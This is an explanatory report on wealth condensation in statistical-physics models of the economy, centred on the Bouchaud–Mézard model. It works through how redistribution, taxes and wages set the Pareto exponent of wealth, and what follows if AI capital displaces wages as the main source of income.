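# Wealth condensation when AI capital replaces wages as the main source of income

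## What wealth condensation means and why the source of income matters

Wealth condensation is a state of an economy in which one owner, or a handful, holds a share of all wealth that does not shrink toward zero as the population grows, as the richest person's share would in an ordinary unequal economy. The idea comes from statistical physics, whose methods for large numbers of interacting particles also apply to large numbers of people who trade and invest. In *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, Bouchaud and Mézard (2000) found that a simple model economy can pass from one state to the other at a definite point, much as a vapour turns to liquid at a definite temperature.

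Which side of that point an economy is on depends on where people's income comes from. Gains that grow with what a person already owns widen the gaps in wealth, while income that people receive regardless of what they own limits those gaps. Wages are the main income of the second kind for most households, so if AI capital earned what workers now earn, the economy would lose much of what keeps wealth gaps in check.

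### Wealth, income and wages

Wealth is what a person owns minus what they owe at a given moment. *Physicists' approach to studying socio-economic inequalities* (Sharma and Chakraborti, 2016) counts cash, stocks, property and household goods as assets, and mortgages and other debts as liabilities. Income is the amount a person receives per year. A newly qualified doctor with a large student loan has a high income and negative wealth, while a retired couple in a paid-off house may have a low income and positive wealth.

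People receive labour income (wages and salaries) from work and capital income (dividends, interest, rent and profits) from ownership. The labour share and the capital share are the parts of national income that go to each. Capital income is roughly proportional to wealth, since someone with twice as many shares of a company receives twice the dividend. Earning a wage requires no property, and wealth statistics don't count the ability to earn one, so a household with no measured wealth can live decently as long as somebody will pay for its work.

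### Measuring inequality among 64 people

Suppose 64 people own 100 coins between them. Fifty-six have 1 coin each, seven have 4 each, and one has 16.

The Lorenz curve shows what share of all coins any given fraction of these people holds, counting from the poorest up. The poorest half has 32% of the coins, the poorest 87.5% has 56%, and everyone but the richest person has 84%. If everyone had the same number of coins, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The further it falls below that diagonal, the more unequal the population.

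The Gini coefficient measures the sag on a scale from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to 1, when one person in a very large population holds everything. It equals the average gap between the holdings of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average holding. Here the average gap is 1.03 coins and the average holding is 1.56, so the Gini coefficient is 0.33.

The Pareto exponent, written μ, measures how fast the number of people above a given level of wealth falls as that level rises. In a group of 64 people, suppose everyone has at least 1 coin, eight have at least 4, and one has 16. Each time the threshold is multiplied by 4, the number of people who meet it is divided by 8. Since 4 to the power 1.5 is 8, the exponent is 1.5. The number of people with more than a given wealth w falls as w to the power −μ. Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist, found this pattern among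 the rich of Europe in the 1890s. A lower exponent means more very large fortunes and so more inequality. In *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution*, Wagner (2025) calculates that the "80-20 rule", under which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth, requires an exponent of about 1.16.

If a whole population followed Pareto's pattern smoothly, the richest 1% would hold a share of 0.01 to the power 1 − 1/μ. Small changes in the exponent then matter a great deal:

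| Pareto exponent μ | Share of the richest 1% | Share of the poorest half | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 29% | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 21.5% | 21% | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 66% | 6% | 0.83 |

(The 64 people have a lower Gini coefficient than the table's 0.50 because the example gives everyone in a tier the same amount.)

No real population follows a power law across its whole range of wealth. In British data for 2002, Wagner finds one only above roughly £100,000, below which the number of people falls off exponentially. The exponent therefore describes only the rich, unlike the Gini coefficient, which covers everyone. In their review *Kinetic Exchange Models for Income and Wealth Distributions*, Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2007) place the power law among the wealthiest 5–10% of people. They also report that the exponent is always lower for wealth than for income, which means wealth is more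 unequal. Sharma and Chakraborti give 1 to 3 as the usual range for the exponent. The 2007 review also cites one estimate for India of around 0.9. If that held across the whole top of the distribution, India's wealth would count as condensed.

### Why the line is at 1

The critical value of the exponent is 1 because at that value every tier holds the same total wealth. In the population of 64, the people with 1 coin have 56 coins in all and the people with 4 coins have 28. Each step up multiplies the size of a fortune by four but divides the number of owners by eight, so each tier holds half as much as the one below it. With an exponent of exactly 1, the number of owners would fall only fourfold per step, which would offset the larger fortunes. Below 1, the higher tiers hold more than the lower ones, and most of the wealth belongs to the few people at the very top.

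Extending the same ladder to larger populations gives the share of the single richest person:

| Population | μ = 1.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16% | 31% | 67% |
| 4,096 | 3.7% | 18% | 67% |
| 262,144 | 0.9% | 13% | 67% |
| 16.8 million | 0.2% | 10% | 67% |

The right-hand column shows wealth condensation. As the population grows, the richest person's share of total wealth keeps falling when the Pareto exponent is 1.5, falls very slowly when it is exactly 1, and does not fall when it is 0.5.

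In general, the largest fortune grows as the population size N to the power 1/μ. When μ is above 1, total wealth grows in proportion to N, which is faster than the largest fortune. When μ is below 1, the largest fortune makes up so much of the total that both grow at the same rate. Wagner's claim that the two grow alike for any power law is therefore true only for μ below 1.

Bouchaud and Mézard illustrate the difference by adding up the wealth of 5,000 simulated people one at a time. The running total rises in nearly a straight line when the exponent is 3. With an exponent of 0.5, it stays almost flat for long stretches and jumps each time one of a few enormous fortunes is added.

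They measure condensation with the inverse participation ratio, which physicists write as Y₂. It is the sum of the squares of each person's share of total wealth, and it equals the chance that two coins picked at random (putting the first one back) belong to the same person. Among N equal owners it is 1/N, which approaches zero as N grows. For the 64 people above it is 0.042, not far from the 0.016 that equality would give. For the ladder with an exponent of 0.5 it is about 0.48 at any large population size. In the limit of an infinite population, the average of Y₂ is 1 − μ when μ is below 1, and zero when μ is above 1. An economy is condensed, in the strict sense, if Y₂ stays above zero as the population grows without limit.

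Strictly speaking, condensation occurs only in an infinite population, which no country has. The difference is still clear in a population of millions, where the richest person holds two thirds of all wealth on the condensed side of the threshold, compared with a fifth of a percent on the other side.

### Other uses of the word

Ichinomiya (2012), in *Bouchaud-Mézard model on a random network*, uses a much weaker definition of condensation, that the variance of wealth (the average squared distance from the mean) grows without limit. This happens at any exponent of 2 or less. The ladder with an exponent of 1.5 meets this test because the average squared fortune roughly doubles each time the population grows eightfold, even though the richest person's share goes to zero. Ichinomiya attributes the test to Bouchaud and Mézard, but their paper sets the threshold at an exponent of 1. A reader who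 carries a threshold from one paper to the other could conclude that an economy has condensed when nobody in it owns a noticeable share.

Wagner uses "condensation" for the extreme case in which one person ends up with everything, so Y₂ equals 1. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti describe a trading rule that produces this result. When two people meet, they randomly divide only an amount set by the poorer person's money, and over time one trader ends up with all the money.

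In the yard-sale model, randomly paired people stake a fraction of the poorer one's wealth. Work on this model uses the term "oligarchy" for a state in which a vanishingly small group holds a finite share of total wealth while everyone else has an unremarkable distribution of wealth. This is condensation in the strict sense. A Pareto exponent fitted to the ordinary population would not reveal it, but Y₂ would. One owner with 30% of all wealth, beside millions of people with modest holdings, gives a Y₂ of 0.09.

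### The two forces

Random returns are one of the two forces that set the exponent in models of this kind. They raise or lower a fortune of any size by a percentage, so luck compounds. Suppose two equally clever and equally greedy people start with 100 coins each, and by chance one gains 20% a year for three years while the other loses 20% a year. They end with 173 and 51 coins, a ratio of 3.4 to 1.

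If nothing counteracts this process, the distribution of wealth never stabilizes. Return volatility, written σ, is the yearly standard deviation of an owner's random return. At a volatility of 20%, an owner one standard deviation above the median is about 7 times as rich after 25 years as one who is one standard deviation below it. After a century, the factor is about 55. In any population of fixed size, a few lucky owners eventually hold nearly all the wealth.

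The opposing force is income that does not depend on wealth, such as an equal transfer or, roughly, a wage, which adds to wealth instead of multiplying it. If both people in the example receive 50 coins at the end of each year, they finish with 355 and 173, a ratio of about 2 to 1. The payments reduce the ratio because 50 coins increase a small fortune proportionally more than a large one. Wagner links the two forces to the shape of real wealth distributions. In this account, people lower down build up wealth mainly through wages, an additive process, while people at the top do so mainly through assets, a multiplicative process that produces the power law at the top.

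When both forces act, the distribution of relative wealth can become stable even though individuals keep moving up and down within it. In Bouchaud and Mézard's basic model, the Pareto exponent of this distribution rises when wealth circulates faster between people and falls when returns vary more.

Treating wages as the equalising force is a simplification. Wages are unequal, and people with wealthy parents tend to earn more. A household that spends its whole wage adds nothing to its wealth, although the wage spares it from having to sell what it owns. The equalising effect therefore depends on how much of their pay people save, so even a high labour share could do little to keep wealth from diverging.

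### Where the United States is now

The top 1% of U.S. households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, up from 31.1% a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's quarterly series *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026), which draws on the same accounts, reports that this is the highest share since the series began in 1989. The share that year was 22.8%, according to Duren (2026) in The Independent.

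The bottom half of households held 2.3% of total wealth, according to Beren. The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* puts their holdings at $4.28 trillion. Their share was 3.5% in 1989 and peaked at 4.1% in 1992. It fell below 1% after the housing crash because most of what these households own is mortgaged homes.

These figures are estimates, and the newest are the least certain. The Federal Reserve divides national totals for each kind of asset and debt among groups of households using a survey that runs every three years, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. For quarters after the latest survey, it forecasts how each group's balance sheet has changed.

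Beren puts the top 0.1%'s share of wealth at 15%, a little under half of the top 1%'s share. If wealth at the top follows a power law, this implies an exponent of about 1.5. By this rough estimate, the United States is some way from condensed under the strict definition but already condensed under Ichinomiya's. The exponent does not describe wealth outside the top. If it applied to everyone, the poorest half would hold 21% of all wealth, about nine times their actual share.

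Artificial intelligence could weaken the additive force while adding to the income that follows ownership. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that a record 33% of household wealth was in stocks at the end of 2025, and ties the gains to a rally driven by AI. It also reports that the richest 10% of households owned about 87% of that stock wealth. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* shows that the bottom half held 1.1% of such assets in early 2026. If every share rises by the same percentage, shareholders with the same mix of assets keep their places relative to one another and only the gap between them and everyone else widens, so a rally alone does not condense wealth. The larger worry is about wages. If machines could do all work, as participants in a debate running since December 2025 suppose, the labour share might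 fall towards zero, and people who own nothing would depend on taxes and transfers to replace their wages.

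## The Bouchaud–Mézard model: random returns against redistribution

Bouchaud and Mézard's 2000 model combines random returns and redistribution in a single equation. Its main result is a formula for the Pareto exponent of wealth in terms of the redistribution rate and the volatility of returns. The exponent indicates how far an economy is from condensation.

### The equation

Each person's wealth changes as their investments gain or lose a random percentage and as people buy things from one another. Each person spends a fixed fraction of their wealth per year on what others sell, and that money becomes part of the sellers' wealth.

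Bouchaud and Mézard chose these terms so that the equation would look the same in dollars and in cents, since the unit of money is arbitrary. This symmetry requires every term to be proportional to wealth. The model can therefore include a payment proportional to average wealth, but not a wage of a fixed number of dollars.

In the simplest version, everyone trades with everyone else at the same rate. What a person receives then depends only on average wealth W̄, and one person's wealth W follows

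change in W per year = m W + σ W × (random shock) + φ (W̄ − W)

Here m is the average return, the same for everyone. The shocks average zero, have a yearly variance of 1, and are independent across people and over time. The last term represents collecting a fraction φ of everyone's wealth each year and redistributing it equally. At φ = 1%, a person with ten times the average wealth pays in 10% of the average each year and gets back 1% of it, a net loss of 0.9% of their own wealth. A person with a tenth of the average has a net gain of 9% of their own wealth.

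Barros, Martins and Anteneodo (2026), in *A Fokker–Planck approach to a stochastic multiplicative wealth model*, replaced trade with a flat tax on wealth that the state pays back in equal shares, and found the same distribution of wealth.

Bouchaud and Mézard write J for φ and give their shocks a yearly variance of 2σ², so their σ is the volatility used here divided by √2. Their formula μ = 1 + J/σ² becomes μ = 1 + 2φ/σ² in the notation used here.

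### The distribution of relative wealth

Dividing each person's wealth by the average gives relative wealth, w. The common return m then drops out, so general growth makes no difference to inequality in this model. The distribution of w settles into a fixed shape, with density proportional to

exp(−(μ − 1)/w) / w^(1 + μ), where μ = 1 + 2φ/σ²

This is an inverse gamma distribution. At high wealth the exponential factor is close to 1, which leaves Pareto's power law. At very low wealth the factor is almost zero, because the equal payment quickly raises the wealth of anyone that poor.

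The exponent μ follows from how the largest fortunes change. For a fortune far above the average, the equal payment is negligible, so only random returns and the drain φ matter. The average of w to the power k then grows at a yearly rate of k × [(k − 1)σ²/2 − φ]. When k is small, the drain outweighs the effect of volatility and the average stays finite, but when k is large enough, volatility outweighs the drain and the average grows without limit. In a power law with exponent μ, the average of w to the power k is likewise finite when k is below μ and infinite when k is above it. So μ is the value of k at which the two effects cancel, which gives (μ − 1)σ²/2 = φ.

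Bouchaud and Mézard suggest a volatility of 10% in their convention, which is 14% in the convention used here. An exponent of 2 then requires an exchange rate of 1% of wealth a year, which they admit looks rather small. They also calculate the relaxation time, which is how long rich and poor take to change places. It is 8/(μ²σ²) years for exponents below 2 and 1/φ years for those above 2. In their example it is 100 years.

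The next table shows the model's results at a volatility of 16%, roughly that of a broad stock index. The Gini coefficients come from a formula that Barros and colleagues derived.

| Redistribution rate φ, per year | Pareto exponent μ | Share of the richest 1% | Share of the poorest half | Gini coefficient | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56% | 3 | 7% | 25% | 0.38 | 39 years |
| 1.28% | 2 | 14% | 19% | 0.50 | 78 years |
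| 0.64% | 1.5 | 27% | 12% | 0.64 | 139 years |
| 0.13% | 1.1 | 69% | 3% | 0.88 | 258 years |

Inequality is higher in this model than under a pure power law with the same exponent, because a pure power law has a minimum wealth and the model lets people fall well below it.

No row matches the distribution of wealth in the United States. An exponent of 1.4 would give the richest 1% about 32.5% of all wealth, which is their actual share, but it would leave the poorest half with more than a tenth, over four times what they actually hold. The model also has no debt, so nobody in it can have negative wealth.

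The formula gives the exponent an economy would eventually reach if φ and σ stayed constant. At the exponents seen in rich countries, reaching it takes longer than a lifetime.

### Why any redistribution is enough in an infinite population

The formula gives an exponent above 1 for any positive φ, so wealth never condenses in this version of the model. Suppose ten people among many millions held a third of all wealth. Each year they would pay a fraction φ of it into the pool and get back almost nothing. Their investments do no better on average than anyone else's, so nothing makes up for the loss. At φ = 0.5%, their expected share would halve within 140 years. Other people keep reaching the top through lucky returns, but never fast enough to bring the exponent down to 1.

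Bernard, Bouchaud and Le Doussal (2025), in *A mean-field theory for heterogeneous random growth with redistribution*, restate this result for an economy in which everyone has the same average return. In that case, uniform redistribution, however weak, leads to what they call "moderate inequalities", although at an exponent of 1.1 the richest 1% still hold 69% of all wealth.

### Finite populations

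In a finite population, an exponent barely above 1 differs little in practice from an exponent of exactly 1. The total wealth in each tier of fortunes falls as w^(−2φ/σ²), where w is the size of the fortune, and no fortune can exceed N times the average in a population of N. Between the average and that limit, the total per tier shrinks by a factor of N^(2φ/σ²). When 2φ/σ² equals 1/ln N, this factor is only 2.7, so the top tier still holds more than a third as much wealth as the tier around the average. Bernard and colleagues place the crossover to a condensed economy at about this point.

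The United States has roughly 130 million households, which makes ln N 18.7. At a volatility of 16%, the crossover comes at a redistribution rate of about 0.07% a year, or $700 a year on a fortune of $1 million. The change is gradual. The richest household would typically hold a few percent of all wealth near that rate, and a handful of households would hold most of the wealth at rates far below it.

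Another objection is that a finite population never reaches a steady state. *Breakdown of the mean-field approximation in a wealth distribution model* (Medo, 2008) showed that the power law is temporary if one tracks wealth itself rather than wealth divided by the current average. People's fortunes gradually become correlated, and the spread between repeated runs of the model grows without limit. The power law breaks down after a time proportional to the number of people, which would be billions of years for 130 million households exchanging 1% of their wealth a year.

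Liu and Serota (2017), in *On absence of steady state in the Bouchaud-Mézard network model*, found that the lack of a steady state affects the average level of wealth but not its distribution. In their simulations of 8,192 people, average wealth drifted up or down at random, while relative wealth kept the same distribution and the same exponent. The drift is tiny in a large population. For 130 million households, with an exponent of 3 and a volatility of 16%, it is 0.002% a year. Their derivation only covers exponents above 2, which excludes the United States, but the drift there should still be well under a tenth of a percent a year.

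### Sparse trading networks

The result changes more when people trade with only a few others. A lucky person's spending then goes to those few partners, who spend part of it back, so much of the wealth stays in the neighbourhood.

Bouchaud and Mézard simulated a population in which each person had an average of four fixed partners, chosen at random. The exponent μ fell below 1 when J/σ², in their convention, dropped below about 0.3, and Y₂ was very close to 1 − μ, the value expected in a condensed economy. At a volatility of 16%, this threshold corresponds to an exchange rate of about 0.4% a year, several times the 0.07% at which a fully connected population of 130 million would begin to condense. The threshold also remains in an infinite population, so it marks a true transition.

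Ichinomiya (2013), in *Power-law exponent of the Bouchaud-Mézard model on regular random network*, derived an equation for the exponent when everyone has exactly the same number of partners. It rests on two approximations: that partners' fortunes are independent of each other, and that the average wealth of a person's partners changes slowly compared with the person's own. In simulations of 5,000 people, the exponents came within about 0.1 of the theory. Setting the exponent to 1 in this equation gives the following thresholds:

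| Trading partners per person | J/σ² at the threshold (2000 convention) | Exchange rate per year at 16% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.2% |

Having more partners helps, but slowly, because the threshold falls roughly as one over the logarithm of their number. The same rule applies to finite populations, so a person with 50 partners is in roughly the same position as someone in an economy of 50 people.

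For four partners, the theory gives 0.46 and the older simulation 0.3. The two networks differ slightly, because the number of partners varied around four in the older one. Exponents are also hard to measure near the threshold, where the largest fortunes become a sizeable part of total wealth and no longer follow a clean power law. A range of 0.4% to 0.6% a year is a fair reading of the two results.

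In the 2012 paper, Ichinomiya reports a simulated threshold of 0.35 for four partners. This does not confirm the 0.3, because Ichinomiya counts J per partner and uses the weaker definition of condensation, which puts the threshold at an exponent of 2. In the units of the table above, the 0.35 becomes 1.4, or 1.8% a year.

Medo doubted the four-partner result. He estimated that the power law on a sparse network lasts only for a time proportional to the number of partners, so the original simulation may have been too short or too small. But Ichinomiya later ran simulations long enough for people with four partners to exchange their entire wealth about 1,600 times, and relative wealth still followed a clear power law.

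Condensation also depends on whether people keep the same trading partners. Bouchaud and Mézard solved a variant in which everyone draws new partners at regular intervals. With four new partners every year and a volatility of 16%, wealth condenses only below an exchange rate of about 0.14% a year, and the threshold disappears if partners change fast enough. If people trade only with their neighbours along a line or on a flat grid, wealth in a large population condenses whatever the exchange rate.

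These thresholds apply to redistribution through trade. A national tax whose revenue is divided equally among everyone links each person to all the others, so the fully connected formula describes it better. An economy with sparse trade could therefore avoid condensation with a modest tax of this kind.

### Adding taxes

Bouchaud and Mézard extended the fully connected model to an income tax and a capital tax, which takes a fraction of everyone's wealth each year. The state pays back part of the revenue in equal shares, and the rest leaves the economy. With J now standing for exchange through trade alone, and volatility in the convention used here, their result can be written as

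μ − 1 = 2 (J + f₁T + f₂c) / ((1 − t) σ²)

In this formula t is the income tax rate, T is the yearly revenue from that tax as a fraction of total wealth, and c is the capital tax rate. The fractions of the two taxes that people get back are f₁ and f₂. (The paper measures income tax against what is left after tax, so its rate of 0.25 is an ordinary tax of 20%.)

Tax revenue that the state pays back in equal shares adds to redistribution, just as trade does. The factor 1 − t arises because the model's income tax applies to every change in wealth, so the state takes a share of each gain and refunds the same share of each loss. This makes fortunes fluctuate less, so an income tax raises the exponent even if the state pays none of the revenue back. Real tax systems seldom refund losses so fully and mostly leave gains untaxed until the owner sells, so this part of the effect would be weaker in practice.

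A capital tax that isn't paid back can make wealth more unequal. By itself it would leave relative wealth unchanged, since everyone loses the same percentage. But it slows the growth of wealth, which is the income that the other tax falls on, and so it shrinks the equal payment that the income tax finances. Suppose that trade redistributes 0.5% of wealth a year, volatility is 16%, and average wealth would grow by 3% a year with a fully returned income tax and no capital tax:

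| Taxes | Pareto exponent μ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.39 |
| 20% income tax, none paid back | 1.49 |
| 20% income tax, all paid back | 2.22 |
| The same, plus a 1% capital tax, none of it paid back | 1.98 |
| The same, plus a 1% capital tax, a fifth of it paid back | 2.22 |
| The same, plus a 1% capital tax, all of it paid back | 3.20 |

A capital tax reduces inequality only if f₂, the share of it that the state returns, is greater than f₁ × t, the returned share of the income tax times the income tax rate. With a fully returned income tax of 20%, the state has to return more than a fifth of the capital tax. This condition is easy to meet, and even when a policy fails it, the exponent stays above 1 as long as average wealth is still growing. The model also treats money the state keeps as lost, so it leaves out any benefit to people from spending that money on schools or clinics.

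Who receives the payments has little effect on the top of the distribution. Barros and colleagues simulated 10,000 people under a 1% wealth tax with a volatility of about 10%. With equal payments, the Gini coefficient was 0.36. In their theory, it fell to 0.18 when only people with less than 69% of average wealth received anything. The exponent was 3.25 in both cases, because the payments are negligible relative to the wealth of the richest people, whom redistribution affects mainly through the rate at which they pay in. Targeted payments therefore help the lower half of the distribution considerably but don't move the economy further from condensation.

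Targeting also has a limit. In the theory, if the cutoff is even lower, so few people qualify at any moment that each receives an enormous payment, and wealth condenses on the recipients.

### How well the assumptions hold

The model treats each person's returns as independent of everyone else's, but most investors gain when the stock market rises. Shared gains and losses cancel when wealth is divided by the average, so σ should include only the volatility that differs between owners. If half the variance of returns is common to everyone, μ − 1 doubles. An index's volatility of 16% is therefore a doubtful choice for σ, since everyone who holds the index gets the same return. Founders with nearly all their money in one company, by contrast, have returns that differ widely from other people's. If 40% were the typical volatility, the finite-population crossover would rise from 0.07% to 0.43%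 a year.

Volatility also differs between people and over time. In *Switching diffusivity selects Pareto tail exponent in random growth with redistribution*, Arutkin and Vallée (2026) let each person alternate at random between calm and turbulent periods. If the periods are short, only the average variance matters and the original formula holds, but if they are long, people in turbulent periods dominate the top of the distribution. In one example with a fixed average variance, the exponent falls from 3.54 for very short periods to 1.91 for very long ones. Using the average variance therefore understates inequality at the top, though the exponent stays above 1. The calculation assumes that people's turbulent periods don't coincide, although they would in a financial crisis, and it has not yet been compared with data.

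People in the model don't age, retire, die or leave anything to their children. Because relaxation times are a century or more, each "person" is better understood as a family line that passes on its wealth undivided. Splitting estates among several heirs would spread wealth faster, while marriages between rich families would slow the spread. The model also has no explicit wages, although a wage that doesn't depend on wealth acts much like the equal payment.

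*Wealth Dynamics on Complex Networks* compares the fully connected model with real wealth data and finds two mismatches. The model can't produce an exponent of 1 or less, and it passes smoothly from ordinary fortunes to the power law at the top, while real distributions often show a break. The paper proposes sparser networks as a remedy. That may be right for trade, but a low measured exponent could also have another cause.

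The model assumes that everyone earns the same return on average. Bernard (2026), in *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics*, criticises this assumption for ignoring lasting advantages. The guarantee that any redistribution prevents condensation depends on this assumption. If some owners earn more year after year, their returns can replace what redistribution takes from them, and wealth can condense even in a fully connected economy.

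## What the model implies when wages fade

In Bouchaud and Mézard's model, which has no wages, only the equal payment limits inequality. Adding wages to the model shows how much they reduce inequality, and how much redistribution would be needed to replace them if the income workers earn now went to AI capital instead.

### Adding wages to the equation

The derivation that follows is this report's own. Suppose everyone earns the same wage and saves the same part of it, so that each person adds y dollars a year to their wealth. One person's wealth W then follows

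change in W per year = m W + σ W × (random shock) + φ (W̄ − W) + y

Here m is the average return left after people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on living. The shocks cancel across a large population, as do the payments into and out of the pool. Average wealth W̄ therefore grows at a yearly rate of m + ℓ, where ℓ = y/W̄ is saved wages as a fraction of total wealth.

A person's relative wealth, w = W/W̄, changes by their own gain divided by W̄, minus w times the growth rate of the average:

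change in w per year = m w + σ w × (random shock) + φ (1 − w) + ℓ − (m + ℓ) w

The terms in m cancel and the terms in ℓ combine, which leaves

change in w per year = σ w × (random shock) + (φ + ℓ)(1 − w)

This is the equation of Bouchaud and Mézard with φ + ℓ in place of φ, so the exponent is

μ = 1 + 2(ℓ + φ)/σ²

A wage acts exactly like redistribution because it raises average wealth, even though it takes nothing from the rich. Someone with 100 times the average wealth saves the same y dollars as everyone else, which hardly adds to their fortune, so they fall behind the average by almost ℓ a year unless their investments do unusually well.

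The formula holds only if ℓ stays constant, which requires saved wages to grow as fast as average wealth. *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration* (Astuti, 2022) proves a more general version of this condition. In a large class of models with random returns, where richer people earn on average at least as high a return as poorer people, inequality stays bounded if and only if average labour income keeps pace with average wealth. In the proof, random returns raise the Gini coefficient every year, and labour income lowers it as long as labour income is less concentrated than wealth. If labour income shrinks towards zero relative to wealth, only the effect of random returns remains and the Gini coefficient rises to 1.

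### A worked economy

Take an economy whose wealth equals five years of national income. Workers receive 60% of that income and save a tenth of their pay, so saved wages come to 6% of a year's income, or 1.2% of all wealth. At a volatility of 16% and with no other redistribution, the exponent is 1 + 0.024/0.0256, or 1.94. The next table lowers the labour share and keeps everything else the same. (Whether the labour share will really fall so far is a separate dispute, covered in a later section.)

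| Labour share | Saved wages ℓ, per year | Pareto exponent μ | Share of the richest 1% | Levy that restores μ = 1.5, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2% | 1.94 | 15% | none needed |
| 40% | 0.8% | 1.63 | 22% | none needed |
| 20% | 0.4% | 1.31 | 39% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.16 | 58% | 0.44% |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | approaches 100% | 0.64% |

As the labour share falls, the exponent's distance from 1 shrinks in proportion, but the share of the richest 1% rises slowly at first and then fast. In a country of 130 million households, condensation sets in gradually at about 0.07% a year, and the labour share would have to fall to 3.4% to reach that point.

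The model reaches these values only eventually. Its relaxation time is 83 years in the top row and about 230 years at a labour share of 10%. If everyone started with equal wealth and wages disappeared at once, luck alone would give the richest 1% about 12% of all wealth after 50 years, 23% after a century and 47% after two centuries. A real economy would start out much less equal.

The levy in the last column is a flat tax of 0.64% a year with equal payouts. It would raise only 3.2% of national income, about a twentieth of what workers used to earn. In the model, keeping wealth from condensing therefore costs far less than replacing people's pay.

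The calculation assumes people save the whole payout. The levy alone leaves relative wealth unchanged, so only the part of the payout that people save reduces wealth inequality. If they saved a tenth of it, as they did of their wages, the levy would have to be 6.4% of wealth a year, or 32% of national income.

Current American ratios give a somewhat lower starting point. The Federal Reserve's figures for the bottom half of households imply total household wealth of about $186 trillion, roughly six times gross domestic product. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) puts the capital share at 43% in 2014, leaving 57% for labour. If households save a tenth of their wages, ℓ is 0.95% and the exponent is 1.74, which would fall to 1.13 at a labour share of 10%. If they save a twentieth, the exponent is 1.37 and would fall to 1.07 at the same labour share. The saving rate is uncertain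 because the national accounts don't divide household saving between wages and capital income. The levy needed at a labour share of zero is still 0.64%, since it depends only on volatility.

ℓ can also be read as the saving rate on wages divided by the ratio of average wealth to the average wage. The ratio of wealth to wages also matters most in a very different model. *Can rising consumption deepen inequality?* (Silveira de Borba, Anteneodo and Gonçalves, 2026) simulates 1,000 people who are employers, employees or unemployed. They spend money into a common market, and employers draw random amounts of revenue from it and pay a fixed wage. As the ratio of wealth to wages rises, the Gini coefficient rises too, and at high ratios the middle class disappears. The paper reports that the relationship between the ratio and the Gini coefficient is consistent with international data.

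Faster spending also raises inequality in these simulations. Since wages are fixed, all the extra spending becomes profit, and the labour share falls. When wages can respond to the labour market, this sometimes reduces inequality and sometimes increases it.

### When wages do not cover necessities

In the model so far, people spend a fixed part of their wages and a fixed fraction of their wealth. But they have to pay for food and rent even when wages are low. If necessities cost more than wages and transfers bring in, people have to draw on their wealth, and ℓ + φ becomes negative.

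Suppose average household income is $80,000 and average wealth is $400,000. At a labour share of 10%, the average wage is $8,000. If necessities cost $16,000 and there are no transfers, each household must draw $8,000 a year from its wealth, which is 2% of average wealth. The wealth of a household with ten times the average then grows 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the average. A household with a tenth of the average runs out of wealth in a little over five years, with average luck.

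No stable distribution exists in this case, so the formula for the exponent no longer applies. The gap keeps widening while poorer households go into debt or go without necessities. Estimates of the redistribution rate in the United States, discussed in a later section, have also been negative at times. A levy of 2% a year would only cancel the shortfall. Reaching an exponent of 1.5 would require a levy of 2.64%, or about $10,600 per household. If automation made necessities much cheaper, both the shortfall and the required levy would shrink.

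### Wages against the growth of wealth

The ratio of saved wages to wealth, ℓ, adjusts over decades, although the table above treats it as a free parameter. Average wealth grows at a rate of m + ℓ. If wages grow at a steady rate g, ℓ settles at g − m, where wealth and wages grow at the same rate. If m is at least g, wealth always grows faster than wages and ℓ goes to zero. Astuti found the same condition in a version of the model without consumption.

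This explains an apparent contradiction with *The Distribution of Wealth and Fiscal Policy* (Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu, 2011), in which the exponent doesn't depend on labour income. In that model, each household works for 45 years, with one random rate of return and one level of earnings throughout, and leaves its estate to a single child. The child's starting wealth is the parent's starting wealth times a random factor α, plus an amount that comes from earnings. If α is independent from one generation to the next, the exponent is the value of μ at which the average of α^μ equals 1, and this condition doesn't involve earnings.

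If everyone's earnings in this model were half as high, everyone's wealth would eventually be half as high too, and the ratio of wealth to earnings would return to its original level. In the worked economy, the ratio also recovers if wages drop once and then grow at their old rate, but this takes about 80 years. A lower labour share changes the exponent permanently only if wages also grow more slowly or wealth grows faster. Automation could well make wealth grow faster. With wealth at five years' income, a rise in the capital share from 40% to 90% raises the average return from 8% to 18% a year, and m rises too unless owners spend the extra return.

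Benhabib and colleagues also assume that α averages less than 1 and that earnings are positive. Together these assumptions guarantee an exponent above 1, so the theorem excludes the case in which wages fade relative to wealth.

Their simulations do include condensed economies. The simulation that best matched the wealth share of the richest 1% (34.1%, against 34.7% in the data) had an exponent of 1.04, compared with an estimate of 1.49 from the Forbes 400 list for 1988–2003. In that simulation, the child of someone with the highest rate of return was 2 percentage points more likely than chance to earn it too. When that advantage was raised to 5 points and wages were left unchanged, the exponent fell to 0.72.

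Taxes also changed the exponent. With a 20% estate tax, raising the capital income tax from 5% to 20% increased it from 0.79 to 1.24. Abolishing the estate tax while keeping a 15% capital income tax lowered it only from 1.04 to 0.99.

The simulations did not return the revenue from these taxes to anyone. When people earn wages, even an unreturned capital tax reduces inequality, because it raises ℓ by slowing the growth of wealth but not of wages. Benhabib and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to another effect, that taxing returns makes them less variable.

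Saving links ℓ to economic growth. Quevedo and Quimbay (2019), in *Piketty's second fundamental law of capitalism as an emergent property*, built a kinetic exchange model in which randomly paired people produce goods, trade and save a fraction s of what they produce. They then gave everyone a fixed salary and had them save the same fraction of it. In simulations of 1,000 people, the ratio of total wealth to yearly income settled within 0.15% of s/g, where g is the growth rate, both with and without the salary. The ratio therefore doesn't show who owns the wealth.

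Their averaged equation for one person's wealth has the same form as Bouchaud and Mézard's, except that everyone's wealth grows at the same steady rate. Without random returns, it can't produce condensation. The salary also stays fixed while production grows exponentially, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

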